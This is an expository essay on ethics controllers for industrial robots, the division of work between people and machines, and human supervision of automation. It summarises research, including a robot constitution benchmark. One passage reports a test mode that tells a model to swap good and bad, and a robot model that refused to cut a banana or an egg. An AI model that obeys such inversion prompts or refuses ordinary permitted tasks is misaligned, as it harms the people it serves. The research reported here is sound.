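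This is a sensible design, but much depends on the classifier. Suppose a guided vehicle detects a worker lying in the aisle and classifies the situation as normal, with an obstacle ahead. The safety filter would stop the vehicle from running the worker over, but the vehicle would not call for help. The controller would not log an ethical decision, because it never made one, so the designers might never learn of the mistake. An unrecognised situation is safer in this respect, because the controller treats it as an ethical matter.

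### A train fire and a plant fire

Trentesaux and Karnouskos illustrate the controller with two simulated fires. They used NetLogo, a program for modelling many individuals who each follow simple rules.

In the first case, a driverless train with 90 passengers detects a fire while in a tunnel. The classifier recognises the situation, but the rules still allow the train to stop immediately, at the end of the tunnel, or 300 metres beyond it. If the train stops immediately, the passengers have to reach safe spots inside the tunnel or find their way out. If it continues, the fire spreads through the train while the doors are closed, although passengers can move through the coaches towards the doors. The digital twin simulates all three options and counts the deaths in each.

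In the second case, a plant with 37 workers detects two fires at once. Its designers had planned only for a single fire, so the classifier does not recognise the situation and the controller tries its four default behaviours. One is the usual procedure of sounding the alarm, opening all the doors and leaving the workers to head for the nearest exit. The other three also sound the alarm, but each directs everyone to a different exit: west, east or north.

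| Case | Option | Saved | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, 90 passengers | Stop immediately | 63 | 27 |
| | Stop at the end of the tunnel | 84 | 6 |
| | Stop 300 m beyond the tunnel | 83 | 7 |
| Plant, 37 workers | Alarm only, all doors open | 28 | 9 |
| | Alarm and west exit | 32 | 5 |
| | Alarm and east exit | 12 | 25 |
| | Alarm and north exit | 21 | 16 |

The controller therefore stops the train at the end of the tunnel and sends the workers west. Trentesaux and Karnouskos conclude that designers who leave such mechanisms out may cause worse results than those who include them.

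Trentesaux and Karnouskos also warn against taking the numbers literally. Their fire model lacks realism, and the people in it only react to what is around them. A person in the model dies when the temperature passes a threshold. This leaves out smoke, although they mention choking as a danger of stopping in the tunnel. They also treat every spot away from the train as safe once passengers are outside, which favours the later stops.

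They report only one result for each option, with no repeated runs, so the difference of one passenger between the two later stops is no reason to prefer either. The 21 extra survivors from leaving the tunnel are harder to dismiss, but that result depends on how far the exit is and how fast the fire spreads. If the train needed another ten minutes to get out, stopping immediately might be better.

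The comparison also somewhat favours the controller. Trentesaux and Karnouskos acknowledge that a human driver already looks for a good place to stop, so a train that stops immediately in the tunnel is worse than current practice. A designer could also run the three simulations years earlier and write "in a tunnel, continue to the end" into the train's rules. A live digital twin is worth having only if the best stopping place varies from fire to fire and the twin can identify it in time. To find out, researchers would have to simulate many fires and compare the controller with the best fixed rule.

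The plant example is a better argument for live prediction, because two simultaneous fires are the kind of combination that designers overlook. But it also shows the danger of wrong guidance. Sending everyone west saves four more workers than the plain alarm, while sending them east saves 16 fewer. A controller that picked one of the three exits at random would save about 22 on average, compared with 28 for the alarm. A controller whose only mistake was to choose east instead of west would have to be right more than 80% of the time to do better than the alarm.

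Trentesaux and Karnouskos concede that a faulty sensor could lead the controller to give harmful advice. They also assume that every worker obeys, and do not simulate what would happen if some distrusted the advice, followed their friends or went back for someone, as real workers might. The digital twin also has to finish its simulations quickly and keep repeating them as the fire develops.

The controller can also choose only from the options its designers gave it. None of the four behaviours sends different workers to different exits, although that might well save more than 32. Dennis and Fisher see a more general need for machines to suggest new courses of action as well as veto or rank existing ones. In 2018 they reported that researchers in Bristol were working on an ethical layer that would request more options when it judged that none of the available ones was ethical enough.

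### Ethics or evacuation planning

Trentesaux and Karnouskos count survivors because hardly anyone disputes that fewer deaths are better. This makes the calculation easy, but their simulations therefore never present the controller with an ethical disagreement. They call the train's three stopping rules deontological, but none of them forbids anything on moral grounds. The choice between them depends on the number of casualties, so an evacuation planner with no interest in machine ethics could have reached the same answer.

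A test of a machine's ethics would need options that differ in more than the total number of survivors. Suppose that closing a fire door would save ten workers but trap one who would otherwise have escaped. A controller that counts survivors would close the door, while a rule that a robot must not harm a human would seem to require keeping it open. The doctrine of double effect might permit closing it, because the closed door, not the one worker's death, saves the ten.

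Whether the worker lives would depend on whether the ethical controller's designers had foreseen the situation, and it is hard to see why that should matter morally. If they had foreseen it, the rule would apply and the door would stay open. Otherwise, the controller would fall back on predicted casualties and close the door, provided that closing doors was among its default behaviours.

The plant simulation may have a similar problem that doesn't show in the results, because Trentesaux and Karnouskos report only totals, not who survives. Some of the five who die on the way west might have escaped if the system had let them choose their own door. The guidance might still be justified, just as a doctor is justified in recommending the treatment with the best odds, but it would transfer risk in a way that Menon and Alexander want designers to justify.

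I think the simulations mainly demonstrate evacuation planning, which is still worth doing in a plant even though tracking every worker's location reduces their privacy. But they provide little evidence that the controller can handle cases where its rules and predictions disagree. Handling such cases is the main reason for combining the two.

### How easily an ethical robot becomes a harmful one

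A machine that can predict what will help people can also predict what will hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One humanoid robot played the human, who had to move to one of two response buttons without knowing which was correct. A second humanoid robot was an assistant that knew the answer.

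About once a second, the assistant inferred from the "human's" direction which button the "human" was approaching. The assistant then evaluated five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, and pointing at either button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up, assuming the "human" would go wherever the assistant pointed. It scored each robot's predicted position between 0 and 1, with higher scores for positions farther from the wrong button. A robot on the wrong button scored about 0.08, and one a metre away scored more than 0.99.

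Vanderelst and Winfield then changed a single line of code, which determined how these scores counted:

- When the assistant maximised the "human's" score, it waved and pointed to the correct button if the "human" was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise did not interfere.
- When it maximised its own score, it went to the correct button itself, whatever the "human" was doing.
- When it maximised the negative of the "human's" score, it pointed to the wrong button if the "human" was heading for the correct one. It gained nothing by this.

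The experiment was small, with three repetitions shown for each case, and the "human" was a robot that always followed the assistant's advice. A real person might stop listening after losing once or twice. The third version of the assistant did harm by using a prediction of what the person would do and the person's trust in its advice. A cruder machine could not do harm in this way, so the result shows more than the fact, which someone could raise as an objection, that it has always been easy to build a harmful machine without an ethical layer.

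The same change would be far more serious in the plant. A controller that minimises deaths sends the workers west. If someone reversed the sign of the score, the controller would send them east, and 25 would die instead of five. A programmer could do this by accident, and the change might go unnoticed until there was a fire.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider requiring a robot to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable it if the check failed. They expect this would not stop a determined designer or hacker, and conclude that preventing misuse requires regulation and law. I agree that engineering cannot prevent deliberate misuse, but it could do more to prevent accidents. Attempting a proof like the one Dennis and colleagues produced would expose a reversed sign, because the engine would no longer choose the action least bad for people. Engineers would have to repeat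 the proof after every change to the software and protect the approved version from tampering. They could also have a separate program compare the controller's advice with the plain alarm and block any advice that it predicted would do worse. This program would need its own simulation and sensors, or the same fault could affect both.

### Written rules for robots run by foundation models

The methods described so far require designers to turn ethics into formulas or scores. Foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data, can instead take rules in ordinary language. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that roboticists in 2009 thought it impossible to program Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics because the laws "are in English". These laws, from a 1942 story, require a robot not to harm humans,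 to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority.

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind call such a set of written rules a constitution. The designer puts it at the start of the model's instructions, and the model then judges whether a proposed action would violate it. To test constitutions, they built a benchmark called ASIMOV. One part uses ordinary scenes from robot and head-mounted cameras, to which AI models added hazards, such as a small child beside the robot. Another part uses scenarios based on hospital reports of real injuries, and another contains ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. The model being tested judges whether each instruction is undesirable, and its score is the share of answers that match human judgements. The evaluation sets contain 2,273 actions or instructions, with 1,140 human labels.

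They also generated constitutions automatically. An AI model wrote a rule to prevent each imagined accident, and software merged the rules into a shorter list. The model then repeatedly looked for a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result and amended the rule to cover it. Human designers would otherwise have to search for these exceptions themselves.

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions on one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran each test in a normal mode and in an adversary mode, in which they told the model to swap good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly. The adversary mode shows how much of the good behaviour comes from the written rules and how much from the model's own sense of right and wrong.

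| Constitution | Rules | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Three Laws | 3 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 3 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 2 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| Generated from science fiction, amended twice | 32 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Generated from images, amended ten times | 128 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

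The constitution with the highest average score beats having no constitution by almost 26 points, but nearly all of this gain comes from the adversary mode. In normal mode it gains only about four points, and two lines about being a good person do slightly better. Even the four-point gain may be overstated, because Sermanet and colleagues had to ask the model without a constitution a different and more ambiguous question. Long and specific rules therefore seem to matter mainly when something has corrupted the model. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" still works then, because applying it doesn't require a judgment about what is good.

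However, specific rules can make a constitution unwieldy. The best one has about 300,000 characters, which is too long for most people to review and slow for a robot to process. Amending a constitution doesn't always improve it, either. Amendment raised one generated constitution's average score from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds of it made the Three Laws worse.

Sermanet and colleagues also tested constitutions as a second check on a driving robot whose main model had already accepted a dangerous command, such as to hit a pedestrian. Some constitutions caught every dangerous command, but the test covered only seven situations. The model also caught all seven without a constitution when it had to reason step by step and was reminded that the situation was real.

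The familiar problems with rules reappear here. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard the banana refusal as a failure of common sense, but the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. They accept that rules in a constitution may conflict and that no constitution can be perfect.

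A model with common sense can often fill the gaps between written rules, which a formal policy cannot do. But designers lose the kind of proof that Dennis and colleagues had, because nobody can check every response that a foundation model might give. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes to bring formal checks into the development of AI, with a configurable order of priorities that resolves conflicts and explains the result. It also describes recent work that verifies ethical requirements on a system's behaviour over time. The examples there are software that makes predictions about loans and criminal defendants, which is very different from a robot handling metal parts beside a worker.

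The scores are rather old, because newer models have replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google DeepMind has also revised the benchmark. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which adds video and tests whether a model respects physical constraints, using categories inspired by safety standards for industrial robots. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on the company's robot models, the new version also has better coverage of unusual real-world injuries.

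*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, summarises three weaknesses that ASIMOV-2.0 found. Models were better at interpreting danger from text than from video, none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body, and the smaller models that run on the robot scored lower than large models in the cloud. These weaknesses are serious in factory work, where a robot has to track moving people, account for how hard its arm can press, and react without waiting for a distant server.

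Google's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, came with a further test called ASIMOV-Agentic. *ARC* describes this test as necessary but insufficient, because it only checks a model under test conditions. It doesn't certify the whole system or settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site, which someone at the site still has to decide. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a factory that adds a rule that robots must freeze whenever people are around, which would make a robot useless in a hospital that needs it to work near patients.

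## How functions are divided between people and machines

Whoever installs a robot has to decide which jobs it should do, as well as how it should behave while doing them. The first decision is called function allocation. A function is a task the whole system must get done, such as finding cracked castings or keeping an aisle clear, and designers can give it to a person, a machine or both together. In the simulated plant fire, the designers had the ethical controller choose the exit and the workers walk to it. They could instead have had a fire warden choose, with the digital twin's predictions on a screen.

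### Comparing abilities

An obvious method is to give each function to people or machines, whichever perform it better. Engineers usually trace this method to *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report in which ten psychologists compared people with the machines of their day. They wrote it for the American board planning the future of air-traffic control.

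| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light and sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Recalling relevant facts after a long time | Deduction, including computation |
| Reasoning from cases to general principles | Doing many things at once |
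| Exercising judgement | |

Experiments supported some of these entries. In one, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then showed them their instruments. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin levelling the aircraft, and an autopilot would have responded much sooner. Fitts and his co-authors admitted that some of their other statements were little better than informed opinion.

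Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2015), in *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*, describe a more careful version from 1983 guidance for nuclear power plants. Analysts estimate how well a person and a machine would each perform a function. If only one would perform it acceptably, that one gets it. If neither would, the designers should change the function or keep it only as a last resort. If both would, it ordinarily goes to whichever is substantially better. Cost, proven experience and workers' preferences are considered only when the difference is small. Under this rule, a machine that packs boxes much faster than people do would ordinarily get the job, even if packing were the only part of the shift that workers enjoyed.

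The usual objection to this method is that it treats abilities as fixed and functions as separate. Fitts and colleagues warned that they could not foresee what machines might do, and cameras with trained software now recognise many patterns that would have needed a person in 1951. An engineer can update the list as machines improve, but it is harder to allow for the way a person's performance at one function depends on which others that person has. An inspector who handles castings all morning learns how a bad one feels. If a cobot takes over the handling because it is stronger and steadier, the inspector may become worse at judging castings, even though judging them is still the inspector's job.

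Fitts and colleagues, known for their list comparing the abilities of people and machines, also concluded that human tasks should keep people active and be interesting in themselves, and that machines should monitor people rather than the reverse. A designer has to think about the whole job to reach these conclusions, because they don't follow from comparing abilities one by one.

### Automating whatever can be automated

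Another principle is to automate every function that technology allows and leave people the rest. Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, a report to NASA, calls this the technology-centred perspective. It has produced very reliable machines and has often improved fuel efficiency and navigational accuracy. There can also be an ethical case for it, since a foundry that automates the pouring of molten metal protects its workers from burns, whatever work it leaves them.

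Johnson found that the functions automation leaves to the pilot are scattered across the flight deck and do not form a coherent role. The same thing can happen on a packing line where workers only clear jams, peel off crooked labels and answer alarms. These tasks are unrelated, and workers do them only because nobody found a way to automate them.

They also tend to be difficult at the worst moments, because automation works well in the conditions its designers expected but gives little support outside them, when people most need it. In 1983, the US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* already described jobs that combined very high responsibility with very little to do. The next section is about whether anyone can do such a job well.

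As machines improve, fewer tasks are left to people, but this does not always make their job better. Someone who steps in twice a year, rather than twice a day, gets almost no practice at it.

### Designing for complementary work

The work psychologist Gudela Grote and her colleagues in Zurich developed KOMPASS, a method for dividing functions between people and machines. It assumes that people and machines are too different to compare on a single scale, and that a good design lets each support the other. Analysts look first at the work system as a whole, then at each person's job, and only then at the division between person and machine. At this last step, they ask whether the person can follow what the process is doing, how far the machine determines when, where and how the person works, who has authority over decisions, and whether the division can change.

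On the packing line, designers who worked this way might have the operator set up the machines for each new carton as well as clear the jams, even if software could do the set-up by itself. An operator who does both learns from each jam which setting caused it, so the two functions together make a better job than either alone.

The objection to complementary design is that it gives no definite answer. A design that gives the operator more authority may also tie the operator more closely to the machine's pace, and the method cannot weigh the gain against the loss. A company also has to pay for the analysis, and perhaps for set-up work that software could have done. Managers who want a number for a business case will find comparing the abilities of people and machines more convenient.

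The word "complementary" can also be used more loosely than Grote uses it. *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, a systematic review (Begum and Aqlan, 2025), reports that researchers want people and machines to make up for each other's weaknesses, with people supplying an understanding of context and machines processing large amounts of data. This is close to the 1951 comparison of human and machine abilities, with newer entries. Complementary design in Grote's sense also requires checking what kind of job the person ends up with.

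### Ten levels of automation

People and machines often share a function, and designers then have to specify how. A widely used scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles. Its ten steps, as Johnson lists them, are roughly these:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has decided |
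| 2 | Helps to work out the options |
| 3 | Also suggests one, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not perform |
| 5 | Selects an action and performs it if the person approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked |
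| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

Before such scales existed, designers mostly either automated a function fully or left it to people. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment on intermediate levels of automation, which researchers had proposed to keep operators involved and aware of what the system was doing.

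However, the scale combines questions that designers might want to answer separately. Levels 2 to 4 concern advice, levels 5 and 6 concern consent, and levels 7 to 9 concern what the person learns afterwards. A guided vehicle could act without consent and still log every decision for anyone to read. That vehicle would be far more useful to an accident investigator than one that asked permission but kept no record.

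The scale also describes the machine's part more fully than the person's. Suppose an inspector at level 3 has four seconds per casting. The inspector can reject the computer's suggestion but has no time to form a different opinion. A technician at level 7 who knows the machine's weak points might undo its work several times a shift. Although level 3 formally leaves more control to the person, the technician probably has more control in practice than the inspector.

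### Setting a level for each stage

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale of automation with four. Designers set separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. They argued that these choices matter because automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them.

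Suppose that a cell inspects gear housings for cracks, with a cobot, a camera and one inspector. The designers would have to make a choice at each stage:

- To gather information, the cobot could turn every housing in front of the camera along a fixed path. At a lower level, the inspector would guide the arm by hand to look again at a doubtful spot.
- To analyse it, software could mark possible cracks on every image, or it could pass the housings that look sound and show the inspector only the others.
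- To decide, the inspector could choose between accepting, repairing and scrapping each housing, or the software could choose and wait for approval.
- To act, the cobot could put the housing in the right bin, or the inspector could lift it there.

Even when a designer reserves the decision for a person, the automated stages before it limit what that person can decide. Suppose that 1,000 housings arrive in a shift and 20 are cracked. The software flags 19 of the cracked housings and, by mistake, 49 sound ones. The inspector sees only these 68 and can pass the 49 sound ones, but cannot reject the last cracked housing because it never appears on the screen. The factory could truthfully claim that a person makes every decision to scrap a part, even though software alone cleared 932 parts for sale.

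If the inspector looked at all 1,000 housings with the software's marks on them, they would have a chance to find the last crack. At ten seconds each, the checks would take almost three hours, and a tired inspector might miss more cracks than the software. The right choice depends partly on how much harm a crack could cause. A cracked housing in a garden tool is a nuisance, but one in a lift could kill somebody who had no say in how the factory divided its work.

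Begum and Aqlan describe a framework for supervising automated vehicles in which machines do most of the information gathering and analysis, but decisions are only moderately automated. In simulation, the framework improved operators' performance and situational awareness without making them rely too much on the automation. This is encouraging, but the case of the gear housings shows why moderately automating decisions does not guarantee that a person has much to decide.

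Another difficulty is that real work may not divide into four stages. In a reply to fellow researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models derived from human information processing may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. An inspector who tilts a housing towards the light is acting, gathering information and analysing it at the same time. The four stages are still a useful checklist for designers, but they are a poor guide to how the inspector will actually work.

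### What any allocation has to satisfy

Pritchett, Feigh and Kim set out five requirements that every allocation of functions should meet, rather than searching for the best allocation. Joe and colleagues describe their method as comprehensive and robust.

The most basic requirement is that each person or machine must be capable of every function it is given. This sets a minimum level of ability, and doesn't require giving each function to whichever performs it better. Designers can easily apply the requirement too leniently to machines by checking only that they perform well in expected conditions, whereas a nurse, for example, would also be expected to handle unexpected ones.

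Each person or machine must also be able to handle all its functions together. A low average workload can hide periods of overload. Suppose one operator looks after four cobots, each of which needs three minutes of help an hour. That is 12 minutes of work an hour, which looks like too little. But if a bad batch of parts stops all four at once, the last cobot waits nine minutes for help, and the operator spends that time hurrying. Functions are also easier to manage together if they draw on the same knowledge, which is a reason to prefer a coherent job to a collection of leftover tasks.

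The allocation must require only a reasonable amount of teamwork. Dividing a task always adds work, because the parties have to report what they have done, wait for each other and avoid getting in each other's way. Johnson gives the example of an airliner that crashed at Nagoya in 1994 after this coordination failed. The autopilot had entered the mode for breaking off a landing and was commanding a climb, while the first officer was pushing the nose down to continue the approach. He felt strong resistance in the controls but did not realise that it came from the autopilot, and his pushing did not disengage it. Each controlled part of the aircraft, and they worked against each other until it crashed. Johnson attributes the accident partly to an allocation that gave the pilot no coherent picture of who was doing what.

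The allocation must suit how the work unfolds over time. Two functions can look independent in a diagram but affect each other in operation, as an aircraft's pitch and speed do. Johnson's project therefore tested four allocations, from highly automated to mostly manual, in a computer simulation of an airliner's descent and landing. It also varied how far ahead the pilot planned, how much the pilot could handle at once, and whether the flight met a late descent, a change of route or an unexpected tailwind, giving 144 combinations in the full design. Its measures included the pilot's workload, how often the automation interrupted, and how much monitoring resulted from the pilot being responsible for something that the automation controlled. A factory with a digital twin could run similar tests before buying any robots, but it would need a believable model of its workers as well as its machines.

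Finally, the division of work should be decided deliberately and early in the design. Changing it after the machines are built is expensive, and companies may try to make up for a bad division with extra procedures and training.

These requirements would rule out many bad designs. But an allocation could meet all five and still give one worker every dull task and another every interesting one, provided both could cope. The requirements concern whether the team will get the work done, so a designer who wants to know whether the division is fair needs further criteria.

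### Changing the allocation while the system runs

In dynamic allocation, functions move between people and machines while the system runs, because an allocation that suits routine operation may not suit an emergency. *A Generalized Framework for Human-Machine Function Allocation* (Huang, She and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of trigger for these changes: the operator may become tired, overloaded or distracted; the machine may fail or perform worse; the task may become harder or more urgent; or the environment may change, for example when heat makes an area unsafe for people.

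The framework starts with units of work that can sensibly be assigned to one party, human or machine. Designers rule out any party that lacks the necessary abilities. While the system runs, further rules score each remaining party's suitability for the current situation, and a final comparison determines which is best. In the framework's examples, an overloaded person scores 30, and a person without enough time scores 0. For a problem that needs complex reasoning, a machine scores 30, while a person with adequate time scores 90.

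Huang and colleagues' numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the allocation of a task depends on how designers combine the rules. Suppose an overloaded operator has adequate time to diagnose a complex fault. One rule gives the operator 30 and another gives 90. If the system averages the scores, the operator gets 60 to the machine's 30 and keeps the task. If it takes the lower score, the operator and the machine tie at 30. The designer may have regarded this choice as a technical detail, but it determines whether operators can keep a task they might do well.

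Either the operator or the machine must also have the authority to change how work is divided between them. The machine can make the change quickly, even when the operator is too busy to ask for help, but it has to monitor the operator and may take away work the operator wants to keep. Operators who order the change themselves keep control, but have one more thing to do when they are busiest. A compromise is to prepare a few complete allocations in advance, which the operator can call up by name. The ten-step scale applies to this decision too, since the machine could suggest a change, make it after approval, or make it unless the operator objects.

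The rules for transferring a function from a person to a machine can differ from the rules for transferring it back. It is often safe for a machine to take over automatically, for instance by stopping a saw when a hand comes too close. Handing a function back automatically is more dangerous because the person may not be ready.

Handovers also take time. Suppose a cobot can take over a lifting task from a tired worker and save five seconds per part, but each handover takes 40 seconds while the two adjust. Handing the task over and back takes 80 seconds, so the change saves time only if the cobot lifts more than 16 parts in between. Even if it saves no time, the change may be worth making to protect the worker's back.

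A badly designed trigger can make a system repeatedly switch a function between the operator and the machine. If the system takes over a function when the operator's workload passes a limit, the workload falls below that limit. The system then gives the function back, which raises the workload and triggers another takeover. Engineers can prevent this by setting a lower limit for giving work back than for taking it away. Even then, each change makes it harder for operators to predict what they will be responsible for in ten minutes, and therefore to plan.

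Huang and colleagues report that dynamic allocation had not really entered practice in complex, safety-critical systems by 2024, and these difficulties may help explain why. Later proposals allocate functions according to how trustworthy each party is, and they raise the same questions about authority and handover.

### Knowing how to cooperate

Marie-Pierre Pacaux-Lemoine and her colleagues, who study cooperation between people and machines in manufacturing and other fields, distinguish know-how from know-how-to-cooperate, a distinction that helps with handovers. Know-how is a party's ability to do the task itself. Know-how-to-cooperate is its ability to work with the other party by working out what the other is doing and intends to do, noticing when their plans interfere, and resolving the conflict.

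At Nagoya, the first officer and the autopilot both had the know-how to fly the aircraft but lacked the know-how to cooperate, since neither recognised the other's goal. A designer who took this approach would also ask how the person and the machine could each identify the other's goal, and might provide a shared workspace, such as a display where both record their assessment of the situation and their planned actions.

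In the inspection cell, the display could show that the software is about to scrap a housing because of a dark line near a bolt hole. An inspector who knows the line is a harmless casting mark could correct the software before the cobot moves. The correction might also improve decisions about later housings, if the software can use it.

Joe and colleagues point out that people and machines have only a limited ability to anticipate each other's intentions, even through a well-designed interface, and that appeals to team spirit do not motivate machines. A person may therefore have to do most of the cooperating. If so, designers should count this effort as part of that person's workload, because a cobot that needs constant explanation may take more effort than it saves.

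### How good the evidence is

To map research on function allocation in human-machine teams, Begum and Aqlan searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for work from 2000 to 2024. The first search found 10,058 papers, and a refined one found 5,467. They kept 149 papers in English for an analysis of authors, keywords and shared references, and selected 17 for closer study. They sorted the findings of these 17 into five themes: coordination, trust, approaches to allocation, design frameworks, and human safety.

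The review found many frameworks for dividing work between people and machines. One uses a task manager that moves work between them according to workload and performance, another relates the level of autonomy to estimated risk, and a third uses models of trust and workload. Researchers had tested several of these frameworks, but in simulation. Simulation is a reasonable way to start and costs much less than rebuilding a production line, but it cannot show whether operators would still accept a task manager's decisions after three months of working night shifts with it.

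The review is also weak evidence about factories. Only one of the 17 studies has manufacturing in its title, while others deal with drones, aviation, or search and rescue. Begum and Aqlan searched for several kinds of "teaming", including human-robot teaming, but not for "human-robot collaboration", a common term in work on cobots. They may therefore have missed industrial trials. Their summary lists only one study under human safety, more likely because of how they searched than because people who design robot cells lack interest in safety.

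### Who decides, and for whom

Managers decide much of the allocation before any engineer compares what people and machines can do. A manager who orders a one-operator production cell from a supplier with a standard design has already settled most of what that operator will do. *Function allocation in complex systems* (2013) argues that allocation should be treated as a choice about the whole organisation and made in an explicit early stage of design. It recommends involving the people who commission, pay for, build and use the system, who should rely on evidence, discuss the choice in terms of risk, and work through scenarios of how the system might operate.

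Practical reasons alone justify consulting workers about how functions are divided. Joe and colleagues observe that most allocation methods assume that people will work well as a team. A team's performance depends on leadership, communication and trust among its members, and the people on the shift know much more about these than the designer does. They can also identify functions that no diagram includes, such as listening to a machine while walking past it.

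Consultation has limits. Workers who first hear of a system after the company has bought it can influence only the details. People whose jobs the system removes will not be among its users, so a rule to consult users would leave out those with the most to lose.

Workers also have an ethical claim to be heard, because two ways of dividing the work can give the same output and treat people very differently. In one version of an inspection cell, a collaborative robot lifts the housings while an inspector judges the doubtful ones and decides when the software needs correcting. In another, the software makes every judgement and a person loads and unloads the housings, because a worker costs less than a second robot. Even if both cells pass the same number of sound housings per hour, the loader works within reach of the robot's arm all day and risks a strained back. The loader also makes no important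 decisions, while the inspector has a skill to develop.

A designer who chooses the second cell to save money has moved a physical risk onto the loader. Menon and Alexander's demand that designers justify such transfers applies here, although no hazard analysis would count the dullness of the job as a risk. Automating a paint shop protects workers from fumes but may also remove the most skilled job in the building, and the painters may disagree about whether the change is worthwhile. Some people would also prefer steady loading to a day of difficult judgements.

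Fitts and colleagues wanted human jobs to be interesting so that people would remain efficient. This argument is useful for persuading managers, but it justifies interesting work only by its effect on productivity. If a study found that bored loaders moved just as many housings, the argument would give a manager no reason to improve their job. The loaders would still have a reason to want it improved, because they spend eight hours a day doing it.

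## The human as supervisor and fallback

A company that runs an autonomous machine usually keeps a person responsible for it. A person in the loop approves each action before the machine takes it. A person on the loop watches the machine act and can intervene. A person out of the loop can neither approve actions nor intervene, because the machine acts unobserved or too fast. If the machine is a guided vehicle, an operator in the loop would confirm every detour, one on the loop would watch a screen with a stop button beside it, and one out of the loop might read about the detour in the log afterward.

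These terms describe a person's formal position, which the ten-step scale of automation divides more finely. An operator who is formally on the loop but is reading a message when the vehicle turns into a blocked aisle is out of the loop for those few seconds. Many supervisors are also fallback operators, who must take over when the machine fails or reaches its limits.

### The argument for a supervisor

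Designers cannot foresee everything, so an attractive solution is to let the machine run but keep a person who can overrule it before its mistakes become accidents. This works only if the person notices that something is wrong, understands it, has time to act, and then does better than the machine would have.

To prevent an accident, a supervisor has to notice the failure, understand it, act in time and act well. If the supervisor succeeds at each step in nine out of ten of the cases that reach it, only about two in three accidents are prevented (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The supervisor may still be worth employing, but a company that had expected 90% of accidents to be prevented would have more than three times as many as it expected.

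### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument against relying on a human supervisor or fallback in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed process plants and aircraft. She used "irony" for a result opposite to the one expected. Designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running, and they leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

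One of these tasks is to take over when the automation fails. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may now perform like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

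Knowledge fades as well. Operators learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and they remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Those who controlled a plant manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a fallback operator who has to act quickly has very little information.

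The operator's other task is to monitor the system. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

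The operator cannot check each decision as it happens, because the company installed the computer to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. It is not clear why human judgement should be good enough to approve a decision if it was too poor to make that decision.

The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get any practice.

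Later evidence supports the point about knowledge better than the point about physical skill. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation turned off. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step, and recognising instrument failures. A factory that wants to preserve its operators' skills might therefore do better to have them practise diagnosing faults than moving the machine by hand.

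### Noticing the failure

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured how well people monitor automation. Volunteers steered and managed fuel in a simplified flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any engine fault the system missed. They caught about 33% of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. People who had only the gauges to watch did well even when reliability was constant.

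Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for this tendency to monitor a machine too little because it usually works. These volunteers had other things to do, so it was sensible to look less often at the part that seemed to be running well on its own, even though the word "complacency" suggests laziness. The next section discusses how far people should trust a machine.

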